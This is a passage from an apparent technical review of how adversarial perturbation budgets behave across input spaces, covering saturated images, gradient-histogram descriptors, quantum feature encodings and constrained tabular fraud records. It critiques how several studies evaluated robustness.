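| CIFAR-10, black and white | 8/255 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Digits, original | 0.3 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
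| Digits, most blurred | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| Digits, black and white | 0.3 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |

Saturation at p = 16 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by only about two points. For the adversarially trained network, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 49% to under 1%. The budget was 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both cases, so even budgets with the same number and nominal unit can differ greatly in difficulty.

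In the original photographs, a pixel at 0.51 is a third of the perturbation budget away from mid-grey. At p = 16 it becomes 0.81, almost ten budgets away. The attack can no longer turn light pixels into dark ones, but it has more freedom within the light range, so no single conversion factor describes both effects. For example, a pixel originally at 0.60 can now take any value that corresponds to an original brightness between 0.55 and 0.68, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 before.

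Black-and-white images are the extreme case. If every pixel is 0 or 1, rounding recovers the original image after any perturbation smaller than 0.5. Even perturbations of up to 0.3, a large budget on this scale, therefore remove no information, and a classifier that rounds its input first is unaffected by them.

Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which shrinks the box. But when they let the attack leave the legal range, adversarial accuracy at p = 16 stayed at 79.4%. Saturation also moves the classes further apart. To test this, they shrank the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until the average distance between classes matched that of moderately blurred digits. The adversarial accuracies were still 94.6% and 98.6%, against 91.3% for the blurred digits, so distance doesn't fully explain the difference. (They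 measured Euclidean distance, while the attack used the maximum norm.)

Some of the difference comes from learning rather than from the input space alone. On the original photographs, the adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 90.3% of its training pictures but only 43.2% of the test pictures, so its robustness around the training data didn't generalise. A better training method might therefore narrow the gap between the versions. Ding and colleagues found no complete explanation, but their practical warning is well supported. Changing the photographs' brightness curve, as a different camera setting might, also changed adversarial accuracy considerably while clean accuracy barely changed.

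They also ran an edge detector over pictures of clothing and trained networks on the resulting outlines. Adversarial accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 65.3% on the original pictures, although the outlines contain less information and were harder to classify without an attack. However, the attack altered the outlines after the detector had produced them. A small change to the original picture might make an edge appear or disappear, which changes an outline pixel by 1, far more than the attack's budget allowed. Robustness to changes in computed features is therefore weak evidence of robustness to changes in the pictures they come from.

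### From pixels to a gradient histogram

Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, perturbed the pictures before applying the feature map, a classical image descriptor called the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG divides a greyscale picture into small cells and measures how brightness changes around each pixel. In each cell, it adds up the strength of these changes by direction, then rescales the totals so that contrast matters less. With 64 × 64 pictures, 8 × 8-pixel cells and six directions, the descriptor has 384 numbers.

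One study computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, then extracted descriptors from the perturbed images and tested classical classifiers trained on clean descriptors. This is a transfer attack that also crosses from pixel space to descriptor space. With a pixel perturbation of 4/255, FGSM reduced the classical classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and the descriptor's settings. PGD reduced it by about 9% to 42%.

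These losses refute the idea that the descriptor filters out adversarial perturbations, but they probably overstate the classifiers' sensitivity. The reported accuracies appear to come from the same photographs on which the models were trained. Hsain and colleagues also give cross-validated accuracies, measured on photographs held out of training, for the standard descriptor settings:

| Classifier | Training photographs, clean | After FGSM | After PGD | Held-out photographs, clean |
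|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 33.4% |

For three of the four models, accuracy after FGSM is close to accuracy on unseen clean photographs. The kernel support vector machine, for example, had memorised many of its training examples, and moving those examples in any direction could be enough to lose the accuracy gained from memorisation. Only the linear model, which had memorised almost nothing, shows a clear loss that this can't explain. The study has no control with random pixel noise of the same size, which would have tested this explanation.

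Chance may also account for some of the differences between models. Two of the experiments used the same descriptor settings and the same clean photographs, but a small neural network's clean accuracy was 48.5% in one and 42.0% in the other.

A pixel budget of 4/255 also does not give a budget for the descriptor. Suppose brightness changes at 15 degrees throughout a cell, so that the whole total falls into the bin for 0 to 30 degrees. The attack raises two rows of pixels by 4/255, lowers the next two by the same amount, and repeats this down the cell. The difference between the rows above and below each pixel then changes by 8/255, or 0.031.

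| | Smooth wall | Sharp edge |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the brightness change | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| Directions after the attack | 86° and 94° | 12° and 18° |
| Rescaled bins before | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Rescaled bins after | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

On the smooth wall, the first entry changes by 1, the largest change possible, while on the sharp edge no entry changes. The same pixel budget therefore changes the descriptor by very different amounts, and which entries change depends on the picture. A budget of 1 in the descriptor would cover both cases, but it would also allow any combination of entry values, including combinations that no picture produces.

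Evaluators could instead measure the displacement (the difference between a photograph's descriptor before and after the attack) in standard deviations of each entry. This would show whether a classifier failed because its input moved far or because it responded strongly to a small movement. Hsain and colleagues found that rescaling over blocks of 3 × 3 cells instead of single cells raised the kernel machine's accuracy under FGSM from 31.0% to 59.8%. They suggest that the larger blocks average out the perturbation. But these blocks also gave the classifier five times as many features and raised its clean accuracy to 86.2%, so it may instead tolerate more movement. If the displacement is as large with 3 × 3 blocks as with single cells, their explanation is wrong.

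Displacement would also help explain why FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and descriptor settings. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full 4/255, while PGD starts at a random point and may leave many pixels closer to their original values. Hsain and colleagues think instead that PGD adapts too closely to the network on which it is computed, which is plausible because FGSM also transferred better to a second neural network. If the two attacks moved the descriptor equally far and FGSM still did more damage, direction would be the better explanation.

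The study reports an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the altered pictures and the originals at a budget of 8/255. That is too low for ordinary pixels, because changing each pixel by at most 8/255 keeps the cosine above 0.99 for a picture with a typical brightness of 0.5. Either the perturbations were larger than stated or the similarity was computed on different vectors, possibly the descriptors themselves.

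### Rotation angles and amplitudes

Quantum classifiers need a feature map to encode a table row as a quantum state. With angle encoding, each feature sets the rotation of one qubit. With amplitude encoding, the features become the coefficients of the qubits' joint state, so nine qubits can hold 2⁹ = 512 features. The encoding changes both the number of inputs and how a perturbation budget affects each one.

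In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared these encodings with a classical neural network on digits and on AZ-Class, a tabular dataset of Android malware with 23 classes. Principal component analysis compressed the data to 9 numbers for angle encoding and 512 for amplitude encoding, while the classical network used all the original features. The attacks used the same numerical budgets on all three models. The table shows the results on AZ-Class at ε = 0.10, using quantum circuits with two layers. Each accuracy under attack is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of it that the model kept.

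| | Clean accuracy | Share kept, FGSM | Accuracy, FGSM | Share kept, PGD | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical network | 95.9% | 30% | 29% | 10% | 10% |
| Angle encoding | 49.8% | 32% | 16% | 31% | 15% |
| Amplitude encoding | 40.1% | 2% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |

Nowmi and colleagues conclude that shallow angle-encoded models outperform the classical network at this budget. These models kept a larger share of their accuracy under both attacks, but they were more accurate than the network only under PGD. Nowmi and colleagues extend the claim to a 50-layer angle-encoded circuit, which kept 15% of its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.15, while the network kept 13%. However, the circuit's accuracy under this attack was about 5%, compared with 12% for the network and about 4% for random guessing among 23 classes.

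They attribute the angle-encoded model's advantage to the way each feature acts on its own quantum bit. The number of inputs could also explain the advantage. A step of 0.10 in each of 9 numbers has a Euclidean length of 0.3, while the same step in 512 numbers has a length of 2.26. The components' scale also matters, but the description of the compression doesn't give it.

Amplitude encoding divides each feature vector by its length, because the squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1. A step of 0.01 in each of 512 entries has a length of 0.23, which can turn a vector of length 1 by up to 13 degrees but a vector of length 10 by only 1.3 degrees. Two records that differ only in overall size therefore give the same quantum state and the same prediction, but the larger one can withstand a larger perturbation.

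Comparing the encodings therefore means comparing complete systems, which doesn't isolate the effect of the quantum part. An evaluator could give a classical network the same 9 components in the same units and perturb those components in both models. Comparing circuits of different depths that use the same encoding is fairer. On AZ-Class at ε = 0.01, the two-layer angle-encoded model kept 39% of its accuracy under FGSM and the 50-layer model kept 16%, although their clean accuracies also differed.

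In their roadmap *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, Catak, Seo and Cali (2025) compared perturbations of classical features with perturbations of rotation angles, using a two-qubit circuit and a synthetic dataset with two standardised features. PGD on the features lowered accuracy from 88% to about 71% at ε = 0.5. Noise on the angles had almost no effect, with accuracy averaging 88.4% across all budgets. They infer that quantum classifiers are more vulnerable to perturbations of their classical inputs than of their quantum states.

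The experiment can't support that inference, because it changed the attack along with the space:

| | Features | Rotation angles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 88% to about 71% | Not tested |
| Random noise | Not tested | Almost no effect |

If each feature is used directly as an angle, adding 0.1 to the feature also adds 0.1 to the angle. The perturbations in the two columns are then in the same space, and the whole difference between them comes from using the gradient to choose a direction. If the angle is instead c times the feature, a budget of ε on the features is equivalent to a budget of cε on the angles.

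Random noise would look weak even on an ordinary linear model. With two equally weighted features, uniform noise at twice the minimum adversarial budget succeeds in only one draw in eight, and its success rate never exceeds one half, however large the budget. The slight rise in accuracy isn't surprising either, because the circuit misclassified 12 of the 100 test records before any attack, and noise can push some of those back across the boundary. The missing cells would take little work to fill, and the quantum intrusion-detection study did apply both FGSM and noise to the same angles.

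A budget can also be set to depend on the number of features. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *When cheap gradients fail*, studied how many measurements an attacker needs to estimate a quantum classifier's gradient. The attacker estimates each entry of the gradient by averaging repeated runs of the circuit, and the average is noisy because the number of runs is finite. Their budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. For a single step with d features, they find that the total number of runs grows like d² if the budget is fixed and like d^(5/2) if the budget grows like √d.

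The second choice makes the budget proportional to √d because the length of a vector of d similar features usually grows at that rate, so the perturbation remains the same fraction of the input. If the perturbation is spread evenly, it also changes each feature by the same amount whatever d is, as a fixed maximum-norm budget does. This choice assumes that equal relative changes are equally small for the classifier's task. If extra features only spread the same information more thinly, the distance between the classes doesn't grow, and a budget proportional to √d eventually exceeds that distance.

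The extra factor of √d also depends on how the attacker's success is defined. Suppose the true gradient's length doesn't change with d and the attacker will accept a fixed shortfall in loss compared with a perfect gradient. A larger step magnifies the effect of pointing in a slightly wrong direction, so the attacker needs more runs. If the attacker instead accepts a shortfall of, say, 10% of the perfect attack's loss increase, the budget cancels and the number of runs grows like d² under both choices. (The cost matters only if the attacker can't simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer. Li and colleagues' own circuits were small enough to simulate.)

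### Records that could exist

On a table, the feature box contains many records that could never occur. Suppose a bank checks a 48-month-old account that made three payments this week, of 20, 40 and 60 euros. Its fraud model reads four standardised features:

| Feature | Value | Standard deviation | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 48 months | 40 | Cannot change |
| Number of payments | 3 | 2 | Whole number |
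| Total spent | 120 euros | 100 | Sum of the payments |
| Average payment | 40 euros | 25 | Total divided by number |

Model A has weights of −1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on these features, in the same order, and gives the fraudulent record a score of 0.3. The L1 norm of the weights is 2.0, so the minimum adversarial budget is 0.15. At that budget, FGSM produces an account aged 54 months with 2.7 payments, a total of 105 euros and an average of 36.25. An account cannot become six months older overnight, the number of payments must be whole, and 2.7 payments averaging 36.25 euros add up to about 98 euros rather than 105.

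Repairing the perturbed record doesn't give a valid test of the same budget. If the evaluator restores the age, rounds the count back to 3 and recalculates the average from the total, the average becomes 35 euros. The score is now 0.16, so the model still detects the fraud. The average has also moved by 0.2 standard deviations, which exceeds the budget.

A better method starts from what the fraudster can change, the payments. At any budget below 0.5 the number of payments can't change, because one payment is half a standard deviation. Lowering each payment by the same amount lowers the average by that amount and the total by three times as much. In standardised units, the total moves by 0.75 for every 1 that the average moves. The four-dimensional box shrinks to a line, along which model A's score falls by

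0.4 × 0.75ε + 0.4 × ε = 0.7ε

and the minimum budget is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The fraudster has to lower each payment by 10.71 euros.

Now suppose a second model, B, has weights of −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and gives this record the same score of 0.3. The minimum budgets are:

| What the attack may change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All four features, independently | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total and average, independently | 0.38 | 0.23 |
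| Only the payments | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Model A is easier to fool when FGSM can change every feature, but model B is easier to fool when FGSM can change only the features a fraudster controls. Half of model A's total weight is on the account's age, which unrestricted FGSM can change but a fraudster can't. Model B relies mostly on the average payment, which the fraudster controls.

The middle row uses a non-uniform budget of the kind Erdemir and colleagues proposed, which doesn't let the age or the number of payments change. This takes one line of code and gives the right ranking here. It can't enforce the rule that the average equals the total divided by the count, so it still allows impossible records and sets both budgets slightly too low. A budget based on the covariance matrix wouldn't forbid such records either.

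The evaluator can avoid this problem by altering the raw payments, recalculating every feature, standardising the results with the stored means and standard deviations, and then running the classifier. For sums and averages, a gradient attack still works because the gradient passes back to the payments through the Jacobian of the feature map. For counts, the attack has to try adding, removing or splitting payments. For example, removing the 60-euro payment leaves two payments, with a total of 60 euros and an average of 30. This changes the count, total and average by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations.

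The perturbation budget then has to be stated in terms of the raw data, such as "each payment may change by up to 10 euros" or "the fraudster may split one payment in two". In real systems, one payment usually affects several features, such as the day's total, the month's total and the time since the previous payment. It also becomes part of the history behind later records. A change that hides today's payment could therefore make tomorrow's look more suspicious, which an attack on a single feature vector does not account for.

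With the budget fixed, restrictions cannot raise an attack's best possible success rate, because they only remove perturbations. But a fraudster who can choose the payments freely isn't limited to changes of 0.43 standard deviations, so a realistic test may also have to allow larger changes to some features.

Niewzwaag and colleagues, Yadav and colleagues and Zaro all restricted their attacks on tables in some way. None of them ranked the same models on the same records both with and without the restrictions, so we can't tell from their results how often restrictions change a ranking. A ranking is least likely to change if the models put similar shares of their weight on features that can't change or that depend on each other. For linear models, evaluators can easily check whether the ranking changes, because they can find the minimum budget under fixed columns and linear constraints by solving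 a linear program. For other model families, they would have to repeat the attack with the restrictions in place.
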